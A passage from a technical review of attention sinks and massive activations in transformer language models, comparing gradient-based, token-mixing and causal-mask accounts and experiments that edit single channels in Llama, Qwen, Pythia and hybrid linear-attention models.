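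$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + C}\; v$$

where $C$ is a learned positive number for each head. Attention weights depend only on queries and keys, so V-scale leaves their formula unchanged. It mainly affects short value vectors, and sink tokens usually have the shortest ones. The table gives the factors that follow from the formula. The last two columns distinguish the part of the gradient that would turn the value vector from the part that would lengthen or shorten it.

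| $\lVert v\rVert^2$ relative to $C$ | Value vector multiplied by | Gradient across $v$ multiplied by | Gradient along $v$ multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.07 |

$C$ starts at the typical squared length of a value vector in a new model, which is about 52 in the 0.3-billion-parameter version. A sink whose value vector has a tenth of the typical length passes back only 1% to 3% of the gradient it would without V-scale.

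Chen and colleagues trained models with 0.1, 0.3 and 1 billion parameters on 10 to 26 billion tokens. In the 0.3-billion-parameter model, V-scale lowered the median ratio of the first token's gradient to that of other early tokens from about 40.3 to 5.6. In the 0.3- and 1-billion-parameter models, the sink rate stayed high and rose slightly in several layers, while the norm of the first token's hidden state clearly fell. The reduction was strongest in the output of the feed-forward blocks, which V-scale does not directly alter.

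The largest model's perplexity on WikiText hardly changed (22.84 without V-scale and 22.83 with it), so the smaller activations did not result from a failure to learn.

#### Separating gradients from values

V-scale also changes the forward pass, because it shortens the sink's value vector as well as its gradient. A head can then produce an output near zero by attending to any sink whose value vector is fairly short. If standard models need massive activations to keep that vector short, V-scale would remove that need even without its effect on the gradients.

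To rule this out, Chen and colleagues trained another 0.3-billion-parameter model that changes the gradients as V-scale does but leaves the value vectors unchanged in the forward pass. The first token's hidden state again became much shorter, and substantial sinks remained. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that the gradients at a sink contribute to massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues' redesigned models could not show this, because their changes affected both the forward and backward passes.

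The control still doesn't settle whether massive activations develop because they regulate gradients or because they help keep the first token's value vector short. The gradient through the value vectors puts pressure on the first token, but it also trains that token's value vector. In Guo and colleagues' account of mutual reinforcement, for example, this gradient shortens the sink's value vector. If early layers learn to write massive activations because they help keep that vector short, weakening the gradient would slow this learning too. Massive activations would then shrink even if they had never served to regulate gradients. Comparing the sink's value vectors in the control and standard models would help. If they were equally short, massive activations would not be necessary to shorten them.

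The control also affects more than the sink. It holds $C$ at its starting value, so a value vector of typical initial length has its gradient halved in most directions. A control that weakened gradients only at the first token would test the account more directly.

#### Scale and measurement

Chen and colleagues ran the control only at 0.3 billion parameters. Their largest V-scale model has about a seventh as many parameters as LLaMA2-7B, and all of their models share a Llama-like design. The researchers acknowledge that the optimizer, the training data and numerical precision may also influence massive activations.

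Their main measure is the length of a token's hidden state, which cannot show whether any single value exceeds 100 or 1,000 times the median. A quantization test provides some of this missing evidence. When they converted activations to 8 bits using one fixed range for all tokens, the standard one-billion-parameter model almost completely failed to retrieve facts from long texts, while the V-scale model kept much of this ability. Converting only the feed-forward block's intermediate vector had nearly the same effect. Oh and colleagues had traced massive activations to that vector, so this result suggests that V-scale reduced individual extreme values there and not just the overall length.

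### Gradient sinks in other experiments

The gradient account would explain why an extra learned key removes massive activations but an extra sink token does not. Gradients that collect at a sink token pass back through the earlier layers, so training can increase the norm of the token's hidden state, whereas gradients at an extra key and value don't reach those layers. The forward explanation, that a sink needs a distinctive key, predicts the same result.

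Gates also fit this account, because a gate that multiplies a head's output also multiplies the gradient that returns through that head. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* tested this with gated attention in Pythia-410M. The measure of gradient concentration at the first token fell from 25.40 to 5.67, and massive activations shrank. But average attention to the first token also fell, from 0.084 to 0.013, so the comparison does not separate the effect of weaker gradients from that of weaker sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues' model with one gate for all heads is more informative, because its largest activation fell much further than its sink rate. Weaker gradients could explain that difference, but the team did not measure gradients.

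Their models trained only on late positions had few sinks, but their largest activations far exceeded the baseline's. This result is harder to reconcile with gradient sinks, because models with few sinks should have had small activations if sinks were the main source of the pressure. If the large activations are at the first token and the low sink rates hold for long texts, something other than gradient sinks must have produced them.

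### Limiting how tokens mix

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* proposes that sinks and massive activations develop together because both limit how much attention mixes information between tokens. Too much mixing would make the tokens' hidden states alike. In this account, sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between ordinary tokens and the sink.

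A model might need both sinks and massive activations because of how an attention head computes its output. Giving the first token more attention reduces the weight on the other tokens, but it also adds more of the first token's value vector, $v_1$, to every later token. The sink therefore prevents mixing only if $v_1$ is short. Massive activations can help because they make the first token's normalized vector nearly constant, so the value matrix has to map only that one vector close to zero.

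On this account, a model should be able to keep its sinks without massive activations if something else removes the sink's contribution. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* reports such a case, in which removing the sink token's value vector restored the sinks while massive activations were fully suppressed. A block's value vectors do not affect its own attention weights, so in a model with fixed weights, the restored sinks must be in later blocks, whose queries and keys no longer contain the removed vector. This suggests that some later heads can identify the first token without its massive values.

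The results with full V-scale also fit the mixing account, because V-scale shortens $v_1$ directly. The backward-only control fits less easily, since nothing in its forward pass shortens $v_1$. The account would need the further assumption that the weakened gradients kept the model from learning to use massive activations for this purpose.

The paper's theory also covers key and value biases, gates and extra normalization. According to the paper, these can remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks. This matches the results for several models with changed normalization, and for models with biases if attention to the added key counts as a sink. It does not match the results for most gated models, which also lost most of their sinks.

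Limiting mixing may be a useful effect of both phenomena without being why training produced them. Researchers could test this directly by training models that differ in how much mixing harms them and checking whether sinks and massive activations grow together.

### The causal mask as a common trigger

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, looked for a common trigger of sinks and massive activations in the causal mask. The mask forces the first token to attend only to itself, so its attention output contains a single value vector, while the output of every later token normally mixes several. They recreated this condition in 64-token texts with no start marker by making the 16th token attend only to itself in every layer.

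| Model | Sink rate at token 16, unedited | Sink rate at token 16, edited | Sink rate at token 1, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.7% | 84.0% | 91.6% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.1% | 74.2% | 87.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | 15.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.0% | 50.9% | 72.8% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.0% | 47.0% | 67.0% |

The norm of the 16th token's hidden state also became much larger, though less so in Mistral-7B. In the other four models, the first token kept most of its sinks, and many heads therefore split their attention between two tokens. With a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the sink rate at token 16 in LLaMA2-7B was only 1%.

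The early layers produce nearly all of this effect. Forcing the token to attend to itself in only the first three layers gave at least 90% of the full sink rate in every model, and doing so in middle or late layers had almost no effect. Changing the position encoded in the first token's key left its sink rate almost the same in four of the five models and did not lower it in Mistral-7B.

Kiya and colleagues propose that the unmixed value vector, not the attention pattern, triggers massive activations. They tested this with texts that repeat a single token. All copies have the same value vector, so their outputs remain unmixed even when they attend to each other. Every copy developed massive activations, and none became a sink, as Gu and colleagues had found. When they inserted one different token near the beginning, massive activations remained at the copies before it and subsided at those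 after it. The first token then became a sink in 68% to 80% of heads in the two Llama models, but in less than 1% in Pythia-1B, where forced self-attention had worked well. The explanation therefore seems incomplete for some models.

These experiments show that the same condition can trigger both phenomena, but not that it triggers each one independently. An unmixed value vector could lead the early feed-forward blocks to write massive activations, which then create the sink. An experiment could test this by forcing the 16th token to attend only to itself while deleting the feed-forward update that gives it massive values. If a sink still formed there, it would not depend on the massive activations.

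The start marker is a second trigger. When Kiya and colleagues moved it to position 16 in LLaMA2-7B, it was a sink in 76% of the heads, even though it could now attend to earlier tokens. A token can therefore become a sink because it has no earlier tokens to attend to, but the model must also have learned during training to respond to particular tokens.

These experiments all intervened on trained models, so they do not explain why training made the early layers respond to an unmixed value vector. But the causal mask is present from the first training step, before either phenomenon exists, and it lets the first token receive attention, and therefore gradients, from every later token. The mask could start the process that Chen and colleagues describe, in which case the two accounts are compatible.

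### Which appears first in training

If sinks produce massive activations during training, sinks should begin to form before the activations do. The published Pythia snapshots are too far apart to show whether they do, since both appear by about step 1,000. More detailed studies of training have mostly tracked only the activations.

Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, fitted a curve to the ratio between the largest and median activation in 188 layers of the Pythia models. At training step $t$, the ratio is

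$$r(t) = A\,e^{-\kappa x}\log x + K, \qquad x = \tau t + t_0$$

The logarithm makes the ratio rise quickly at first and then more slowly, and the exponential term can later bring it down. For positive $A$ and $\kappa$, the ratio peaks where $\kappa x \log x = 1$. The curve accounted for 98.4% of the variation on average. A good fit is not surprising with five adjustable numbers per layer, and it does not show whether sinks had already formed when the ratio began to rise.

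McClendon and colleagues later found that the same three channels in Pythia-410M remain the largest from about step 4,000 until training ends at step 143,000. The ratio of the largest activation to the median had mostly settled by step 10,000. Other channels then shrank, and the top three channels' share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end of training. Two other training runs of the same model, with different random starting points, produced massive activations in entirely different channels, so which channels become massive depends partly on chance early in training.

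The best evidence that sinks come first is still Guo and colleagues' observation that in one layer of OLMo-7B, attention concentrated on the first token early in training, and the norm of that token's hidden state kept growing long afterwards. Gradient sinks would produce this pattern, but the observation covers only one layer of one model. The hidden state may also have been distinctive enough to attract attention before its norm became very large.

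The order in which massive activations and sinks appear across the layers of a finished model is a separate matter, and it varies more than early comparisons suggested. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* found that massive activations never came after sinks in GPT-2, Pythia or Llama. But in Mistral-7B, Kiya and colleagues saw the relocated start marker become a sink one layer before it developed massive activations. *Before Attention Sinks Form* reports that Qwen3 produces its extreme activations at layer 6, but that at least half of the heads in layer 3 already had a sink for 10 of 50 prompts. The other 40 prompts first reached that share at layer 7. The early sinks cannot depend on activations that appear three layers later in the same forward pass, but they may have formed before or after the massive activations during training.

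Measuring sinks and massive activations at closely spaced training steps would show which appears first. McClendon and colleagues already recorded activations every 50 steps in their small models and saved the full model every 500, so measuring attention in those saved models would narrow the timing considerably. If massive activations began growing first, sinks could not have started that growth, although the gradients that sinks collect could still make the activations larger later.

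## Adjusting single channels in trained models (May–October 2026)

Deleting the first token's early feed-forward update removes the sinks from LLaMA3-8B, but it changes thousands of channels at once. Between May and October 2026, several groups instead edited selected channels of trained models. Some added checks that few earlier studies had. A random-channel control repeats the edit on randomly chosen channels to see whether it does the same damage. A dose-response test sets a channel to a series of values and records the attention at each one.

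### Weakening the sink in Qwen3-4B

In May, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* traced massive activations to one layer in each model: layer 2 in Mistral-7B, layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 7 in Qwen3-8B and layer 6 in Llama-3.1-8B. The two Qwen positions agree with those of Sun, Canziani and colleagues. The Llama position is harder to reconcile with other work, because Oh and colleagues found the origin in layer 2 of the closely related Llama-3-8B. The two groups may use different criteria.

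One of their own tests suggests that the layer is not the only source. When they removed the feed-forward block from layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token still developed large activations in the middle layers, though these activations faded in deeper layers. They did not report what happened to attention.

They conclude that sinks are a downstream consequence of massive activations. Their evidence consists of attention maps and the edit that weakened the sink in Qwen3-4B by zeroing, from layer 7 onwards, the first token's channels with the largest learned scales. They varied the share of channels zeroed in a fine-tuned version of the model and measured average accuracy on five tasks:

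| Share of channels zeroed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.43% |
| 10% | 64.91% |
| 30% | 64.88% |
| 50% | 64.74% |
| 70% | 64.63% |
| 100% | 37.89% |

They argue from these results that weakening a sink helps a model but removing it hurts. The benefit is small and does not occur in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same edit without further training slightly lowered scores on all five tasks tested.

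The claim about removal has a larger gap, because nobody has shown that zeroing every channel removes the sink. Zeroing every channel makes the first token's key zero, so every query gives that token a logit of 0. If most other logits are negative, the token can still receive a lot of attention. The damage also depends on how many layers are edited. For the mathematics tests, the researchers edited only one layer. Zeroing all the channels there changed accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, from 20.3% to 20.9%, and lowered accuracy on the harder MATH500 problems from 43.0% to 38.3%.

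They also compared ways of choosing the channels. Zeroing those with the largest activations lowered accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, from 80.3% to 49.2%, and zeroing a random share lowered it to 56.0%. The random version is an imperfect control because a large random share can include the massive channels. If a new random 10% were zeroed in each of the 29 layers after layer 7, any given channel would have about a 5% chance of never being zeroed. A better control would edit a few random channels and leave the massive ones unchanged.

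### Clamping three channels in three models

*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* introduced a random-channel control in July. Its author clamped the three channels with the largest activations (788, 1384 and 4062 in Llama-3-8B), either to zero or to their median in each layer. The author did this at every boundary between layers, so no later layer could restore the values. The control clamped three random channels in the same way.

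The table shows the average attention to the first token and the prediction loss. The paper lists the losses without naming the models, so their placement in the table rests on the assumption that they follow the paper's usual model order.

| Model | Attention, unedited | Attention, clamped | Loss, unedited | Loss, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.547 | 0.550 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.640 | 0.713 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
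| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.049 | 3.2 | 14.1 |

Clamping random channels raised the loss by at most 0.18 in any of the models and left attention in Llama-3-8B unchanged to three decimals. The sample had only eight texts, but a fall from 0.675 to 0.049 is too large for ordinary variation between texts to explain.

Clamping almost eliminated the sink in Llama-3-8B. The first token's average attention fell close to 0.042, which is about what it would receive if heads spread their attention evenly over the study's 128-token texts. Attention to the first token collapsed from layer 3 onwards, soon after massive activations normally appear, when the edit had had little time to disturb other tokens. This is the most specific evidence so far that a standard model's sinks depend on the channels that carry its massive activations.

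The author also argues that these channels affect only the sink, because the clamp hardly changed the average attention that tokens give to themselves (0.047 before, 0.044 after) and to the preceding token (0.046 before, 0.040 after). But even attention would produce about 0.042 and 0.035, so these figures do not show that selective heads survived. The entropy of attention, which measures how evenly heads spread it, rose from 1.37 to 3.84. The highest possible average for 128 tokens is about 3.88, so nearly all heads seem to have lost their ability to select any token.

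The clamped model's loss was higher than about 11.8, the loss Llama-3 would have if it gave equal probability to each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The clamp also removed the ordinary values that every other token held in the three channels. The even attention in later layers may therefore partly reflect a general breakdown rather than the disappearance of the first token's distinctive key.

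### Why GPT-2 and Pythia kept their sinks

In GPT-2 and Pythia, the clamp ruined predictions but left the sinks in place, so a high loss after an edit is not evidence that the sinks are gone. When Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed massive activations in LLaMA2, they measured only predictions, which left it unclear whether the sinks had disappeared too.

Neither the order in which massive activations and the sink appear across layers nor the correlation between activation size and attention was a good guide to the clamp's effect. Massive activations appear before the sink in GPT-2 and Pythia, but clamping the largest ones did not remove the sink in either model. In Llama-3-8B, both appear at the same layer, and the clamp did remove the sink. Tokens with larger activations tended to receive more attention in both Pythia and Llama, with similar rank correlations of 0.29 and 0.34, even though the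 clamp removed the sink only in Llama.

The study's author concludes that the direction of causation depends on architecture. In this account, models that use RMSNorm and encode position by rotating the whole query and key produce their sinks through a few channels, while models that use LayerNorm produce them by other means. The comparison is too small to isolate the effect of normalization. Llama-3-8B has about 20 times as many parameters as Pythia-410M, and the models also differ in depth, training data and feed-forward block design. Repeating the test on a small model with RMSNorm and a large one with LayerNorm would help separate these factors.

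The number of clamped channels is another possible explanation. McClendon and colleagues found that three channels account for 99% of the squared length of Pythia-410M's sink token. Without those channels, the token's hidden state would still have a tenth of its original length, which could be long compared with the hidden states of other tokens. Normalization would then enlarge the remaining channels about tenfold. Every text in the clamping study began with the same start marker, so the remaining channels could still supply a constant key.

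Such a key would reconcile the clamping result with an earlier one. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted whole feed-forward updates to the first token in Pythia-410M and reported an effect similar to that in LLaMA3-8B, where the sinks vanished. If their deletion removed Pythia's sinks and the clamp did not, the sinks must depend on something in those updates besides the three largest values. The deletion in Pythia would then not be evidence that the massive activations themselves attract attention.

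GPT-2 also shows why it matters to clamp the channels at every layer. When Owen and colleagues zeroed its massive activations in one layer, perplexity barely changed, probably because later layers rebuilt the values. Clamping at every boundary raised the loss from 3.8 to 8.3, or perplexity from about 45 to about 4,000. The clamp also removed other tokens' values in these channels, which may account for some of the difference.

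### Spikes just before full attention

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) studies hybrid models, which use ordinary softmax attention, also called full attention, in only some of their layers. (Su also led the survey of attention sinks and the work on super experts.) The other layers use linear attention, which compresses the preceding text into a memory of fixed size instead of comparing every pair of tokens. This reduces the computation needed to process long texts.

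Su and colleagues tested ten hybrid models with one full-attention layer in every 12, using 500 texts. They followed the token that received the most attention and found that its largest activation peaked immediately before a full-attention layer in at least 99.4% of cases. In one model, they traced a single channel of this token. Layer 11 wrote a huge value to the channel, the full attention in layer 12 used the token as a sink, and layer 12 then added a value of the opposite sign that mostly cancelled the first.

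When full-attention layers are more frequent, the values persist from one to the next. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, activations between two spikes averaged 18% of the spikes' height when one layer in 12 used full attention, and 78% when one in three did. Standard transformers, where every layer uses full attention, keep the values through most of the network.

The team also trained 24-layer models with a single full-attention layer at position 4, 12 or 20. Each time, the spike formed just before that layer. Because nothing else differed between the models, the layer's position must determine where the spike forms. Adding an output gate to the full-attention layer made the spike much smaller. Both results fit the idea that training develops massive activations to serve softmax attention. They also fit the gradient account, since a sink in the full-attention layer would concentrate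 gradients at that layer's input.

#### Deleting the spikes

Su and colleagues then zeroed the first token's four largest values at the input to every full-attention layer in six trained hybrids. Average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. They added controls on 512 prompts for two of the models, both with one full-attention layer in three. The table gives average accuracy on four tasks that require finding information in a text.

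| Edit to the first token's values | 340 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 47.1% |
| Four largest set to zero | 4.5% | 28.9% |
| Four largest set to zero, other channels kept at their usual size | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Four largest set to the average over the prompt | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Four random ones set to zero | 29.3% | 47.1% |

The third row addresses an old problem, that zeroing a channel also enlarges every other channel after normalization. Su and colleagues prevented this by keeping RMSNorm's divisor from before the edit. The smaller hybrid model then recovered about 44% of its lost accuracy, while the larger one got worse. Losing the massive values therefore does harm even when the other channels keep their size.

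Replacing values with their average removes the spike here, because the average is taken over all tokens in one prompt, most of which have ordinary values. In the LLaMA2 experiments, the average was itself massive.

Random channels are still an imperfect control because their values are much smaller than those of the four largest channels. The team looked for four other channels whose combined size came within 5% of the four largest and found none in 4,096 cases for either model. The best substitutes were typically 7% as large in the smaller model and 17% as large in the larger one. The random-channel control in Llama-3-8B has the same weakness.

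The effect can also depend heavily on how many channels are deleted. In a 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid with one full-attention layer in 12, average accuracy was 62.5% without an edit and 62.6% with the largest value deleted. Deleting two values lowered it to 61.1%, and deleting four lowered it to 25.9%. Deleting only two would have suggested that the channels hardly mattered. Other hybrids broke down after losing one value, so no fixed number of channels is a safe choice. These results make it more plausible that clamping only three channels was not enough in GPT-2 and Pythia.

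In another experiment, the team kept the values high between full-attention layers instead of letting them fall. Average accuracy on the four retrieval tasks rose from 35.3% to 37.1% across the six models. In the two models with additional controls, applying the same rule to random channels or to a non-sink token had almost no effect. Persistent massive activations may therefore help hybrids retrieve information. However, the team measured only accuracy and perplexity after the edits, not attention, so the experiments do not show whether the sinks changed.

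### Turning one channel up and down

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, from October, reports the narrowest edit. It examines the feed-forward block in the second layer of LLaMA-3.2-1B, which writes that model's massive activations. In the block's normalized input, the first token's value in channel 894 averages 8.81. In the example shown, the token's values in all other channels are below 2 in magnitude.

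The researchers first tested the block alone with random inputs. It produced massive activations when channel 894 held the largest value, but not when channel 0 or 1742 did. They found a similar channel in five other models. In LLaMA2-7B, this channel works mainly through two intermediate entries, 7890 and 10411. Oh and colleagues had already identified entry 7890 as the largest using a different method, which supports the finding.

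They then ran LLaMA-3.2-1B on ten sentences and replaced the first token's value in channel 894 with a series of other values. They measured the sink score in the next attention block, averaged over all heads. The other tokens have the same queries and keys there as in the unedited model, so any change in attention must come from the first token's key.

The score stayed near 0.89 for every channel value from −2.5 upwards, including values far above the original. At −7.5 and below, it was about 0.46. The standard deviation across sentences was below 0.03. The massive activations were present when the channel was set to 25 and absent at −25.

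Because of this step shape, a dose-response test is more informative than only zeroing the channel. Setting the channel to zero left the sink as strong as before, so a researcher who tried only that value would have concluded that the channel doesn't influence the sink.

#### Why the sink survives at zero

The design of the feed-forward block suggests why the threshold lies below zero. If $x$ is the value in channel 894, the intermediate entry that writes most of the massive activation is

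$$m = \mathrm{SiLU}(g x + b)\,(u x + b')$$

where $g$ and $u$ are weights for channel 894, and $b$ and $b'$ collect the contributions of all other channels. With a positive $g$ and a positive $b$, setting $x$ to zero leaves the first factor positive. SiLU brings it close to zero only when $x$ falls well below $-b/g$.

An invented example shows how this could affect the sink. Suppose both factors reach zero at $x = -5$, and ignore the smoothing that SiLU adds. The activation is then proportional to $(x+5)^2$ above that point. If the activation is 400 at the original value of 8.81, it would be about 1,890 at 25, 52 at zero and 13 at −2.5. With ordinary channels near 0.2, even an activation of 13 would make up about two thirds of the hidden state's squared length, so RMSNorm would still give the first token a distinctive vector.

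In this example, the sink keeps its full strength while the activation falls far below 100, the usual cutoff for a massive activation. The published comparison shows the activations only at the two extremes, so it does not show whether something similar happens in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Plotting the largest activation next to the sink score at every step would show how large the activation has to be for the sink to persist.

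The test also has no random-channel control for attention and does not measure loss. It does not isolate the massive values either, because changing one input to a feed-forward block changes its output in every channel. The drop from 0.89 to 0.46 shows that the sink depends partly on how the block responds to channel 894, but it is weaker evidence that the few largest output values are responsible.

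### What sustains the remaining 0.46

Whether a sink score of 0.46 indicates a sink depends on the length of the text. The score includes the first token's attention to itself, which is always 1. The tokens just after it have few others to attend to, so they also give it a large share of their attention, even if they spread it evenly. *Before Attention Sinks Form* corrects for both effects by leaving out the first 16 tokens' attention and comparing the score with the one that even attention would produce.

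The description of the single-channel test does not give the length of the ten sentences. The next table shows how much it matters.

| Tokens in the sentence | Score if attention is even | Later tokens' attention to the first, given a score of 0.46 | The same, if attention is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.10 |

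With five tokens, the edited model would have no sink, since even attention also produces 0.46. With 20 tokens, the first token would still receive about three times as much attention as it would if attention were even.

The remaining score varies little between sentences, which suggests that it reflects more than evenly spread attention. If attention were even, the score would fall from 0.46 to 0.29 as sentences grew from five tokens to ten, so the ten sentences would have to be nearly the same length to give a standard deviation below 0.03. That is possible, but ordinary sentences usually vary more in length.

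If part of the sink remains, the first token must have some other feature that attracts attention. It differs from later tokens even before the massive activations appear, because it has attended only to itself in the first two layers. The edited feed-forward block also still adds an update to its hidden state, and some heads could recognize the token from either this update or the earlier difference. *Before Attention Sinks Form* found that some prompts in Qwen3 produce sinks three layers before the extreme activation, which shows that the first token can attract attention without one.

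### Comparing the remainder with a sink rate of zero

The partial drop in LLaMA-3.2-1B seems to conflict with the two experiments on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, in which the sinks disappeared.

| | Deleting the update (Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues) | Clamping three channels | Lowering one channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | LLaMA3-8B | Llama-3-8B | LLaMA-3.2-1B |
| What changes | The first token's whole feed-forward update | Three channels at every token and layer boundary | One input to one feed-forward block, at the first token |
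| Measure | Share of heads above 0.3 | Average attention | Average attention in the next layer |
| Before | 0.85–1.0 | 0.675 | 0.89 |
| After | 0 | 0.049 | 0.46 |

The difference in measures alone cannot explain the gap. An average of 0.46 means that at least 23% of the heads in LLaMA-3.2-1B exceed the 0.3 threshold. The clamping study also used an average and found almost no attention above the even level, so averaging does not hide the effect in the larger model.

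The measure and the text length together could explain the entire result. Gu and colleagues chose the threshold for texts of 64 tokens. A head that spread its attention evenly over a five-token sentence would score 0.46 and count as having a sink.

The choice of layer could matter too, because the single-channel test covers only the attention block directly after the edit. Heads there may rely partly on features that the first token has from the start, while heads in deeper layers may rely more on the massive activations. The clamp gives some evidence against this explanation, since attention in Llama-3-8B collapsed as early as layer 3, but the layers of the smaller model may have different roles.

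The models and the edits also differ. LLaMA-3.2-1B has about an eighth as many parameters as the other model, and training may have given it a second way to mark its first token. Lowering channel 894 leaves the feed-forward block running, whereas the deletion removes everything the block would have added. Deleting that block's update to the first token in LLaMA-3.2-1B, on the same ten sentences, would separate the effect of the edit from the other differences. If the score again fell only to 0.46, the block would not be the source of what remained. Repeating both edits on texts of 64 tokens, with attention measured in every layer, would then show how much of the gap comes from text length and layer.

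### Editing the hidden states of all tokens

*Before Attention Sinks Form*, also from October, tested whether broader features of the hidden states influence sinks. The researchers stacked the hidden states of all tokens into a matrix and found the perpendicular directions along which the tokens vary most. They then stretched the matrix along some of these directions and shrank it along others, without changing the directions or the total variation. They made this edit after a layer had computed its attention, so it could affect only later layers.

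Because this design changes up to 32 directions, the researchers could compare the chosen pattern with random changes of exactly the same size, a better control than single-channel edits allow. They applied the pattern in its original and reversed forms and measured the difference in later sink strength. The difference was −0.008 in a Qwen2.5 model, −0.015 in GLM-Z1 and +0.056 in gpt-oss. All three differences were larger than those from most random patterns, with p-values between 0.03 and 0.05.

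The effects are small compared with the collapse in Llama-3-8B, and the same kind of edit strengthened the sink in one model and weakened it in two. In Qwen2.5, the next layer's attention to the first token fell by 0.021, closely following a change in how well queries matched that token's key. Sinks therefore respond to more than one or two channels. This response may still depend on massive activations, because a token with an extremely large value would account for much of the variation that the edit reshapes.
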